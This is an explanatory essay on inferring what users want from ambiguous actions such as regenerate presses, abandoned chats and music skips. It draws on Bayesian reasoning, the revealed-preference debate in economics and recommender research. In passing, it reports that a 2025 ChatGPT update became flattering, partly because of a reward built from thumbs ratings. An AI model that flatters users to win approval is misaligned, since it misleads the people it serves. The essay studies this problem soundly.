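# Inferring preferences from user actions that have several possible motives

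## What an assistant sees and what it has to guess

Inferring preferences from behaviour means using what people do to work out what they want. Music services, online shops, search engines and chatbots record actions such as skipping a song, deleting a draft, closing a chat or asking for another answer, and use the record to decide what to offer next or to train a better model. But people do the same thing for different reasons, and the record includes only the action.

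Behaviour of this kind counts as implicit feedback when a system treats it as evidence of what the user wants. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a survey answer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a toast to give at a friend's sixtieth birthday. The chatbot writes four warm, rather long paragraphs, and the user then presses "regenerate", the button that replaces a reply with a new one. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), a page in Amazon Web Services' guide for interface designers, explains that the model runs again on exactly the same input and that the result differs because language models choose their words partly by chance. The press therefore carries no instruction. The log contains the request, the toast and the time of the press, but not the reason for it, which the user could have given by typing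 "shorter, please".

### Five explanations for one press

The toast may have been unusable because it named the wrong friend or left out the joke the user had asked for. Or the content may have been fine, but the style was too formal, too long or too sentimental. *WildFeedback* (2024), a project that extracts training data from chat logs, has one label for replies that ignored what the user wanted, another for replies with too little detail, and a third for mismatches of style, such as formality or length. The distinction matters because a model that misses the request needs a different fix from one that writes too stiffly. But the labels apply to messages that users typed, and a button press without a message gives an annotator no basis for choosing one.

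A user may also like the toast and want a second one to compare with it. Cloudscape Design System lists this first among the button's common uses, ahead of the case where a user stops a reply halfway because it has become too technical. Some users care a good deal about comparing versions. In *Bring back previous-version toggles after “Try again”*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, ChamJohn5 asked the company to restore a control for flipping between regenerated versions and called it "incredibly valuable" for creative writing, editing and coding.

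The reply may also have failed to display. OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages* tells users to click "Regenerate" after an error message, and to stop and regenerate when a reply hangs. A user who follows that advice may never have read the toast. Some users also press the button by accident, or because they are new to the product and want to find out what the button does.

A design guide and a help page show what their makers expect people to use a button for, and one forum post shows that at least one person used it that way. None of them shows how common each motive is.

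### Recording every press as a complaint

The simplest policy is to count every regeneration against the reply, whatever the user's motive. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried this on a large scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because the app offers the regenerate button for replies that don't satisfy users, pressing it must mean dissatisfaction. One of their labelling rules gave a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise.

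Developers use such labels to build a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Nobody can write out this rule by hand for birthday toasts, so developers train a reward model instead, which predicts how a person would score an output or react to it. They can then use this model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that earn high rewards. Irvine and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the chatbot drafted several replies to each message and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted score.

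The rule can mislabel the toast in both directions. If the user wanted a second version for comparison, the reward model receives a good toast labeled 0. If the connection dropped, the 0 goes to a text that nobody read. If the user hated the toast and closed the window without pressing anything, the toast gets a 1.

Requests for alternatives that are mislabeled as complaints would probably be concentrated in creative writing, because people ask for alternatives most when there is no single right answer, as with toasts, poems, slogans and names for a cat. A reward model trained on these labels would give lower scores to the kinds of text that people enjoy seeing in several versions. More data of the same kind would reinforce this bias, whereas a few random errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out over millions of examples.

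Chai's approach combined this policy with star ratings and whether the user kept talking, and it succeeded by the company's own measure, lengthening conversations by up to 70% in live tests. This suggests that the labels carried some information about what keeps people chatting, but it doesn't show how many of the individual presses were complaints.

Later projects have handled such actions in different ways. The annotation instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) give a request to regenerate its own tag, separate from praise and criticism, which keeps the ambiguity in the data instead of resolving it in advance. *TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for failures in conversations with AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence signal, like a thumbs-down, and one such signal is enough to send the session for a diagnosis of what went wrong. A user who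 copied a perfect answer and closed the laptop could trigger it. A false alarm does less harm there than at Chai, because the session is investigated before anything changes.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta listed regeneration among the user behaviours they could observe on the company's social chatbots. They found such signals "inherently noisy" even after heavy filtering. They took their main reward from trained annotators and ended up using only two user signals to select training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes.

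### Why systems use such actions at all

Most users don't answer when asked what they think, though asking would be easier than inferring their preferences from their actions. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1 to 3%. The paper takes this figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a May 2024 post on a company blog, so the sourcing is weak.

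Direct measurements point the same way, however. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Out of about 36,000 turns of conversation, some 200 had a thumbs rating, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. For the Meta AI chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, counted a "love" reaction on roughly 0.1% of the model's messages. (They file the reaction under implicit signals, although a user who holds a finger on a message and picks out a heart is surely giving a judgment on purpose. The border between the two kinds of feedback moves from one research group to the next.)

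Nam and colleagues say that people at work lack the motivation to stop and grade their tools. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that directly asking for feedback can disrupt the conversation, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests lower satisfaction.

Users who do rate responses are an unusual sample. Wang and colleagues observe that they often have strong opinions, whether positive or negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, draws on thumbs ratings and treats the raters as a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones. About three quarters of those ratings were positive in late 2024. In chat logs, by contrast, negative reactions were more common than positive ones. An automatic labeller found satisfaction in 5% and dissatisfaction in 12% of the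 roughly 89,000 ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, and among the Google developers the wording of messages was negative about seven times as often as it was positive. These figures come from different products and users, so they aren't directly comparable. But a company that looked only at ratings could get a much more positive picture of user satisfaction than one that looked only at transcripts.

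Explicit feedback can also mislead during training. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that OpenAI partly attributed the flattery of a 2025 ChatGPT update to a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Ordinary behaviour, by contrast, takes no extra effort from the user and provides a lot of data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. A model trained on a misread action can therefore reach users the same day, although Cursor tests each version first.

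Such data does contain information about users' preferences. Chang and colleagues asked 59 paid participants to choose between pairs of chatbot answers. A reward model that had only the text predicted their choices 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. A model that used mouse and eye movements reached 64%, which still left more than a third of its predictions wrong. In training experiments, Liu and colleagues sorted users' follow-up messages into positive and negative, then trained a model towards the replies that drew positive messages and away from those that drew negative ones. They found that this can make the model worse.

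### Putting a probability on a motive

If a press can mean several things, a system can estimate how probable each motive is, which is better than choosing one meaning for all presses. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory for revising a belief given evidence. For each motive, the system multiplies how common the motive was before the action by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed action if that motive were the true one. It then divides the result by the sum of these products for all the motives under consideration.

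A case with two motives shows the arithmetic. All the numbers here are illustrative. One hundred people receive the birthday toast. Twenty dislike it and would press "regenerate" only to replace it. Eighty like it and would press only to get a second version for comparison. Of the twenty, 12 press, while the others give up or type what they want changed. Of the eighty, 8 press. The system records 20 presses, and 12 of them came from dislike:

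(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

A press raises the chance that a given user disliked the toast from 20% to 60%. It is good evidence of dislike, but a system that records all 20 presses as complaints is still wrong about 8 of them.

The result depends heavily on how often contented users press. If 24 of the eighty had pressed instead of 8, dislike would account for 12 of the 36 presses, or one in three, and a press would most probably mean "show me another". Yet the log entry for any single user would look the same. Adding the other motives makes the calculation longer but doesn't change the method.

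Data from real conversations show a similar pattern. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project in which people report on their own use of chatbots, compared conversations that stopped after one exchange with conversations in which the user sent a follow-up message. Participants reported failure in 12% of the short conversations and 30% of the longer ones. The paper interprets extended interaction as a sign of difficulty, and reported failure was two and a half times as common in the longer conversations. Even so, participants reported no failure in 70% of them.

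Nie and colleagues counted this same action in a reply's favour. Each reading may be right for the product it came from, but neither would be safe to apply to the other. In a chat with a fictional character, another message probably means that the user is enjoying it, whereas someone debugging a program may write again because the first fix did not work.

### Where the methods come from

Three lines of research, developed largely separately, deal with this problem. The most practical is the study of recommender systems, programs that choose which songs, videos or products to show a person, usually based on that person's past behaviour. Researchers in this field have worked with clicks and other implicit feedback since the 1990s, and they have recently encountered users who know their behaviour is used this way. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews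 with 34 users of Chinese social media platforms and describes people who act with the algorithm in mind, for instance by skipping quickly past videos of a kind they enjoy in the hope of a more varied feed.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which comes from computer science and robotics, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. The program observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. If someone discarded three long toasts and kept a short one, an IRL program might infer a reward for brevity.

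The oldest of the three is the debate in economics and philosophy about revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Critics of this idea ask what a choice shows when the person was hurried, badly informed or acting out of habit. Someone who keeps the first toast because the party starts in five minutes might choose differently with an hour to spare.

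## Deciding what to infer from behaviour

Before a system can estimate why a user pressed "regenerate", its designer has to decide what the estimate is for. The system could predict the user's next action, infer their satisfaction (how well they think this reply served them), or infer their considered preference (what they would want on reflection and with the relevant facts).

Suppose the birthday toast includes a joke about the friend's divorce, and the user has forgotten that the friend's former wife will be at the party. The user thinks the toast is excellent and presses "regenerate" to see whether the chatbot can write another as good. A system that predicts actions only has to predict that the user will press the button. A system that infers satisfaction should conclude that the user liked the toast. A system that infers considered preferences should count the toast as flawed, because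 the user would want the joke removed if they remembered the guest list. A chatbot trained on satisfaction would write more such jokes, while one trained on considered preferences would learn to ask who will hear the toast.

The next action is the easiest target, because the log soon shows whether the prediction was right. Satisfaction is harder, since users have to report it and most don't. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, because people rarely stop to reflect. Economists have argued for almost ninety years about whether actions are enough to show what people want.

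### Preferences as patterns of choice

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without referring to their minds. Economists at the time relied on "utility", a number for how much a person values something. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this project to the common view that nobody could measure utility, which left economics on a weak empirical footing. Samuelson hoped to get the same predictions from observed choices alone. He partly succeeded, and Hendrik Houthakker completed the work in 1950.

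Economists call the central condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. It says that a person who picks one option while another is available never picks only the other from any set that contains both. Suppose a chatbot offers a user a short toast or a long one, and the user picks the short one. Later it offers a short toast, a long one and a rhyming one. The user can pick the short toast or the rhyming one without breaking the axiom, but picking the long one would break it because the short one was still available.

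With this rule, two observed choices can settle a third that nobody observed. Suppose the user picks a short toast over a long one, and the long one over a rhyming one. Offered all three, the user can't pick the rhyming toast, having passed it over for the long one, and can't pick the long toast, having passed it over for the short one. The user must therefore pick the short toast. Since they would pick it from all three, they must also pick it when the rhyming toast is the only alternative.

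*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the philosophy of economics, gives the general result that people whose choices satisfy the axiom act as if they ranked all the options, without gaps or cycles, and always chose from the top of the ranking. Beck describes how economists now use results of this kind to fit a utility function to the choices they have seen and predict choices from sets they haven't seen. A music service does much the same when it ranks new songs by what a listener played last month.

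People often use "revealed preference" loosely for any inference from behaviour to wants, which is uncontroversial. The stronger claim, that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, is disputed. If it were true, a system that predicted choices perfectly would capture all of the user's preferences, and a designer would have no reason to consider anything beyond the next action.

### The guest who leaves the last apple

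The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the stronger claim in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Sen argued that people are interested in revealed preference because they assume that choices reveal something underneath, so an economist who relies on that assumption can't also claim to have got rid of what is underneath. Sen also pointed out that people's choices follow social rules and obligations as well as their own preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* mentions, alongside Sen's criticisms, that an observer who has seen only a few choices can't tell preference from indifference. For example, a user who picked the short toast once may not have cared which one they picked.

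Twenty years later, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen challenged the weak axiom itself with an example. A polite guest at dinner takes nothing from a fruit bowl with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the axiom even though the guest is behaving sensibly. An observer who doesn't know that it's rude to take the last apple would conclude either that the guest's tastes are incoherent or that they changed between the two choices.

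We can remove the contradiction by describing the options more finely, so that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. But *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that any behaviour can be made to look consistent if we may redescribe the options at will. For example, someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has circular preferences, but the circle disappears if we call the first x "x when the alternative is y" and the last one "x when the alternative is z". The philosopher John Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right for the apple, but applying the rule requires a judgment about which reasons make sense, and we can't get that judgment from a record of choices.

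A chatbot user on a free plan with one reply left for the day may keep a mediocre draft of a toast and save the last reply for something else. With fifty replies left, the same user would press "regenerate" at once. If a log records only the draft and whether the user pressed "regenerate", this difference would look like a change in the user's taste in toasts.

### What people believe they are choosing

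In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), the philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a different objection, which matters more for anyone reading logs. He called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. A choice depends on both what a person wants and what they believe about the options, so an observer can infer the preference only by knowing the beliefs.

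Beck's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to show that a choice can reflect a mistaken belief rather than a preference. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion that imitates death, so he could still run away with her, but he doesn't know that. If choice defines preference, Romeo would rather die than elope with Juliet, which is absurd. Beck borrows another example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. It would be wrong to infer from this that Sam likes wasabi.

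When a user presses the "regenerate" button, the relevant belief is what they think the button does. A user who knows it only reruns the model probably wants a different version. Another user may think it tells the chatbot to try harder, or that it will produce something shorter. Both presses leave the same entry in the log, even though the users want different things.

People also have preferences about things they can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy wants Elizabeth to accept his proposal, but the decision is hers. An economist predicting whether he will propose needs to know how much he values her acceptance, but can't learn this from a choice between acceptance and refusal, because Darcy doesn't get to make that choice. Much of what a chatbot user wants is also something they can't choose. For example, the person with the toast wants the guests to laugh but can't choose whether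 they do.

### How far apart the two sides are

Defenders of revealed preference can say that Romeo did prefer death, in the technical sense that economics gives to "preference". *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* replies that economists are free to define their terms but don't use this one as defined. When Donald Trump was elected president, shares in private prisons rose, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. To explain this, an economist has to mention what investors believed about the election and their preference for higher returns, even though nobody was offered "higher returns" as an option.

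Thoma makes a more careful case in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), conceding that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. As Beck explains the proposal, the description has to match what the person thinks the options are and what they will lead to. It also has to include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present rather than absent. On this account, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and Sam chose something that looked like avocado. Once the options are described properly, a preference can still be a pattern in choices, and the economist needn't say anything about motives.

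Beck thinks the second condition reintroduces motives. If believing that a toast is short changes whether someone keeps it, the natural explanation is that the person cares about length. A list of the features that change people's choices is then just a list of what they care about. This seems right as a point about explanation, but it matters less in practice, because an experimenter can discover that a feature affects choices without knowing why. For example, a company could tell half its users that the next version will be shorter and count the presses in each group.

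Another objection is that a pattern of choices can't cause the choices in it. If preferring coffee just means choosing coffee, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" explains nothing. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one account, without naming a cause.

The critics also make concessions. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which are real but unseen, and which scientists know about through their effects. So behaviour is still evidence of preferences even if preferences are in the mind. Beck grants that a preference is a shallow explanation of one person's single choice, and that preferences explain more when they account for large sets of choices.

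Another of Thoma's examples, which Beck uses against her, shows most clearly what the disagreement means for a designer. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. Someone who watches her only on ordinary days will record that she always prefers coffee. That record fits everything the observer saw, but it is wrong about what produces her choices, and it will incorrectly predict coffee before her next important meeting. A chatbot that has learned a user's taste from a dozen birthday toasts is in the same position when the user asks for a eulogy.

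### When people know what they are choosing

People sometimes choose things they know they won't like, so their choices can mislead even an observer who describes the options correctly and knows their beliefs. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a 2018 study of online news reading by Lu and colleagues, in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Maghakian and colleagues take this as evidence that people click on content they expect to dislike. They don't specify whether the 15% is a share of all clicks or of the occasions when such an article was on the screen. If it is a share of clicks, about one click in seven misleads a system that counts clicks as approval. If it is a share of occasions, users passed over most of the articles they strongly disliked, and clicks seem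 rather more informative. Reading time is an imperfect substitute for clicks, since Maghakian and colleagues cite other work showing that it also varies with an article's topic, readability and length.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who do things they don't want to do. They start with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The model assumes that the platform, like the host, means well. The platform goes wrong because it mistakes use for enjoyment, not because it wants to sell advertising.

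Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Items such as posts or videos arrive one at a time. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also keeps the user from doing something else worth W.

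A visit therefore has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a tail that only the impulsive self wants, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. In the tail the user gets nothing and still pays W for each item. Adding the two parts gives

average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can see all this coming. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

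Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, which are illustrative numbers. The user wants five items per visit. The platform now adjusts its content so that it appeals more and more to impulse, while everything else stays the same:

| Probability that impulse demands another item (p) | Average items per visit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
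| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p goes from 0 to 0.9, use nearly triples and the benefit falls by 90%. The platform sees only use, the middle column, so it seems to be doing very well until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who use a service heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

The platform could also have reached nine items per visit by offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, the net benefit is 18 instead of 6, but the average visit is again nine items, so the platform cannot distinguish these cases by average visit length.

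However, an appeal to impulse isn't always bad. People are often glad to have seen content they couldn't put down. Suppose the value of each item rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 4 as p approaches 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the net benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is roughly 0.55, then falls. Even when impulse plays no greater part, use can grow and leave users worse off if the content takes longer to deliver less. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot has the same fault if it takes six messages to reach an answer it could have given in one.

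In the model, counting use is reasonable if no content appeals much to impulse and all of it has roughly the same value, because maximizing use then comes close to maximizing benefit. To check whether this applies, a platform can survey some users to see if changes that increase use also increase reported satisfaction. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the third row of the table, they would say five items, but the log would show nine.

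The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of anyone's use is unwanted. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues cite some experiments that fit it, in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

### Inferring the state of mind behind an action

*The Inversion Problem*, a later article by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), extends the argument beyond self-control. They define an inversion problem as one where the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't contain, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and this time can be converted into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think clicks are usually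 no easier to interpret than echoes, although they seem to be.

More data of the same kind therefore won't help. Another year of logs would let the platform in the example measure its nine items per visit more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the benefit was 6 or 18. Finding that out requires an account of how states of mind lead to behaviour, just as interpreting sonar requires physics.

Kleinberg and colleagues support this with an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022), which compared what an algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These gaps remained after the auditors controlled for users' interest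 in the content. Yet when the auditors asked users which posts they would like to see, users showed about equal interest in posts from both groups of friends.

The proposed explanation is that people scroll without much thought, and that quick choices carry biases that slower ones don't. Because people may hesitate to admit a bias in a survey, it helps that two pieces of evidence don't depend on what users said about their friends' posts. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. An algorithm that predicted clicks accurately would have learned a habit that many users might not endorse.

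The problem also arises in medicine. A program that reads X-rays is usually trained on radiologists' written diagnoses, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Hospitals want the judgment of a rested radiologist, but a program trained to predict the written diagnosis will also learn the mistakes radiologists make when tired, and it will score better for reproducing them.

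Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing actions that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and commenting on it. Content that gets many clicks and few comments may appeal mainly to impulse. They also suggest asking a small group of people what they want and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. They argue that even a partial solution is worth having. Search engines improved once researchers realized that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top, although nobody had a full theory of what searchers think.

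In 2023 the authors knew of no formal method that combined psychology with machine learning to do this. Computer scientists have since made progress on a related problem. *MindZero* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's beliefs and goals together from their actions, so that it can offer help without being asked. This responds directly to Hausman's objection, because the system doesn't have to be told what the user believes. It uses Bayes' rule, as in the example of the 20 presses, but the calculation is much larger because there is no limit to the number of possible states of mind. For each one, the system has to work out what a person in that state would plan to do in order to find the likelihood of an action. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behaviour equally well, since a user who wants brevity and misunderstands the button behaves like one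 who wants variety and understands it.

### Matching the target to the purpose

For some purposes, a designer only needs to predict the user's next action. A company that wants to have computing capacity ready for a second toast needs to know whether the user will press the button, but not why. There is also a moral argument for relying on what people do. A system that overrides users' choices in favour of what they would supposedly want on reflection can be wrong about them, and their choices can't correct it because the system disregards those choices. This argument is weakest where people say they regret what they did.

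Considered preference comes closest to what most people mean by serving a user well. It is the only one of the three targets that catches the joke about the divorce, and the only one that treats the last nine items of a fourteen-item visit as a loss even if each was briefly amusing. But it is hard to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue for inferring it, accept in a note to *The Inversion Problem* that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. A designer can get nearer to it by asking users later, for instance the day after the party, but few will answer, and many things besides the toast will have affected the evening.

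Satisfaction is the most practical target for training a chatbot on individual replies. It concerns one result, so it points to something the developer can change, and users can report it. It can still mislead when a reply is pleasant but bad for the user, as with the flattery in ChatGPT's 2025 update, or when the user doesn't yet know the answer is wrong. In those cases the developer needs evidence from after the conversation, such as whether the code ran or whether the user delivered the toast as written.

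## Listing the possible motives for an action

After choosing a target such as satisfaction, a designer has to list the reasons a user might have for an action. A missing motive causes errors because Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the motives on the list. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 presses of "regenerate" came from dislike and 8 from a wish to compare versions. If 5 more people press it because the toast failed to display, a system that lists only dislike and comparison will still put the chance of dislike at 60%. It will attribute 15 of the 25 presses to dislike instead of the correct 12. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

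### How to build a list

*Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the more careful lists, which covers what programmers do while using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. The researchers started with activities they had noticed while using Copilot themselves. They then built a program that plays back a recording of a programmer's screen and asks the programmer to label each stretch between two logged events. It has a button for every activity on the list, an "I don't know" button and a text box for anything missing. The researchers and three colleagues tried it on their own sessions and added to the list from what people typed into the box. Then 21 programmers labelled 3,137 stretches, including 1,096 Copilot suggestions, and the list of twelve activities covered what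 they did.

A chatbot company could do the same for "regenerate" by replaying people's own conversations to them and asking about each press. This is better than having a researcher guess, though people may afterwards give a sensible reason for something they did without thinking. People can also have two reasons at once. Mozannar and colleagues allowed one label per stretch, and where two activities of the same kind fitted, they asked for the one that took more time. That rule works for activities, but nobody can time the motives of a user who finds a toast slightly dull and is also curious about the next one.

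Interviews and replays are good for discovering motives, but they involve too few people to show how common each one is. Diaries, like the self-reports in *MonitrLLM*, record people's ordinary lives and can reveal motives that don't come up in a laboratory. Asking users for their motive at the moment of the action relies less on memory, and a company can ask many of them. Researchers often combine methods. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a study of why people abandon web searches, used a survey about past searches and a question at the moment of leaving. *Does visual attention help?* (2022), a study of the same behaviour on phones, combined a 43-person experiment with a survey of 1,379 people.

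A designer can confirm some motives directly from logs. If an error message appeared just before the user pressed the button, the designer hardly needs to ask why. Logs can also show unexplained patterns, such as a burst of skips at the same point in a song, but someone still has to think of an explanation.

A list of possible motives could be endless, so the designer needs a rule for when to list two motives separately. A sensible rule is to do so when they imply different things about the result. "Too long" and "wrong friend's name" therefore need separate entries. A user who pressed the button by accident and a user who wanted to see what it did can share an entry, since neither was judging the toast.

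### Skipping a song

Skips are the best-documented of these actions, because music services record billions of them. *The Skip* (Paul Lamere, 2014), a post on the blog Music Machinery, examined several billion plays on Spotify. Listeners abandoned 24% of songs within five seconds, 35% within thirty seconds and 49% before the end, so about half of all skips came in the first five seconds. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (Montecchio, Roy and Pachet, 2019) repeated the analysis on plays from August 2018 and confirmed the results.

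A skip doesn't always mean that the listener dislikes the song. Lamere told a reader of the post that the skip rate was about 46% for albums that listeners had picked themselves, against 55% for artist radio, where an algorithm picks the songs. People surely dislike some songs on the albums they choose, but probably not nearly half of them. Lamere thought that for many listeners skipping is the easiest way to browse, and "not necessarily a down vote". Another reader pointed out that people on phones also skip to reach the track they want, and Lamere agreed with a third that some people skip to avoid advertisements. Lamere counted any exit before the end of a song as a skip, whatever the reason, so the skip rate includes all of these cases.

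Lamere also noticed that songs with a strong hook had high skip rates, and suggested that these songs distract people who want background music while they work. Flo Rida's "Whistle" was one of the most skipped songs in the charts at the time. A recommender that treated every skip as dislike would gradually favour unobtrusive music.

The timing of a skip can hint at its motive. Montecchio and colleagues collected over three billion skips of 100 popular songs and found that skips surge about 3.5 seconds after a song moves from one section to another, such as from verse to chorus. The delay includes the time listeners take to realize they have had enough and to press the button. Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, modelled the skips in each song as reactions to a few musical events and estimated what fraction of listeners left after each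 one. The reaction times were consistent across songs, genres, devices and listening contexts. Listeners also tend to skip the endings of songs, which often contain silence or a long fade-out. Someone who skips during the fade-out has probably heard what they wanted to hear. A skip when the chorus starts may instead be a reaction to the chorus.

Skipping also depends on the session. Meggetto (2024), in *The Users' Behaviour in Audio Streaming Services*, grouped 125 million Spotify sessions from the summer of 2018 by how long the user played each track, and found four types. In "listener" sessions the user plays most songs through, and in "skipper" sessions the user skips most of them. In "listen-then-skip" and "skip-then-listen" sessions the user changes behaviour partway. The data don't show which sessions belong to the same user, so these are types of session rather than types of user.

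On weekdays, 41% of twenty-track sessions were of the skipper type and 21% were of the listener type. For ten-track sessions, the shares were 25% and 28%. Meggetto suggests that people choose songs more carefully for short sessions and put on large, mixed playlists for long ones. But part of the difference may arise because Meggetto measures length in tracks, and someone who keeps skipping reaches twenty tracks sooner.

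Skipper sessions were common when people played their own collections, which again suggests that people skip plenty of songs they like. They were most common in the evening and least common in the morning. Meggetto guesses that people are busy in the morning and can pay more attention to music in the evening. Lamere similarly thought that people skip more when they are engaged with the music. If so, people may skip songs while listening closely and let songs play to the end when they aren't listening at all. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because neither analysis included data on what people were doing while the music played.

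Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, trained a model to predict skips and found that its predictions relied most on the user's behaviour, and less on the song itself and circumstances such as the time of day. A designer should therefore interpret a skip in light of the user's habits. If somebody has just skipped ten songs, skipping the eleventh is weak evidence about that song. The paper also mentions that people may skip a song they like because they recently heard it elsewhere.

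### Comparing skips with thumbs

Pandora's internet radio lets listeners skip a song or give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) trained a model on this feedback to predict which songs a listener would like. The model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each kind of feedback. Researchers can compare any two kinds by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

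| Kinds of feedback compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Skip and thumbs-down | 0.82 |
| Skip and thumbs-up | 0.16 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 0.00 |

The model thus learned to treat a skip much, but not exactly, like a thumbs-down. Mei and colleagues suggest that a skip may share something with positive feedback because listeners sometimes give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it when it plays too often.

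These numbers measure similarity between embeddings, so 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of skips express dislike. When Mei and colleagues trained the model on data from another service, Piki, the embeddings for positive and negative feedback had a similarity of 0.39, although the two judgments are opposites. Training may also have created part of the resemblance between skips and thumbs-downs, because the model used skips as examples of unwanted songs when it lacked a suitable thumbs-down. A service still has good reason to use skips. The Pandora data had thirteen for every thumbs-down, and about a third of users had skipped songs without ever giving a thumbs-up.

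More recent work hasn't settled on one meaning for a skip either. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models infer people's interests from their activity on a short-video platform, classifies skips as negative signals. But it notes that a skip may reflect a passing mood, too much of the same content or a video that doesn't suit the moment. Someone who skips several cooking videos but responds strongly to other videos about food may still love cooking.

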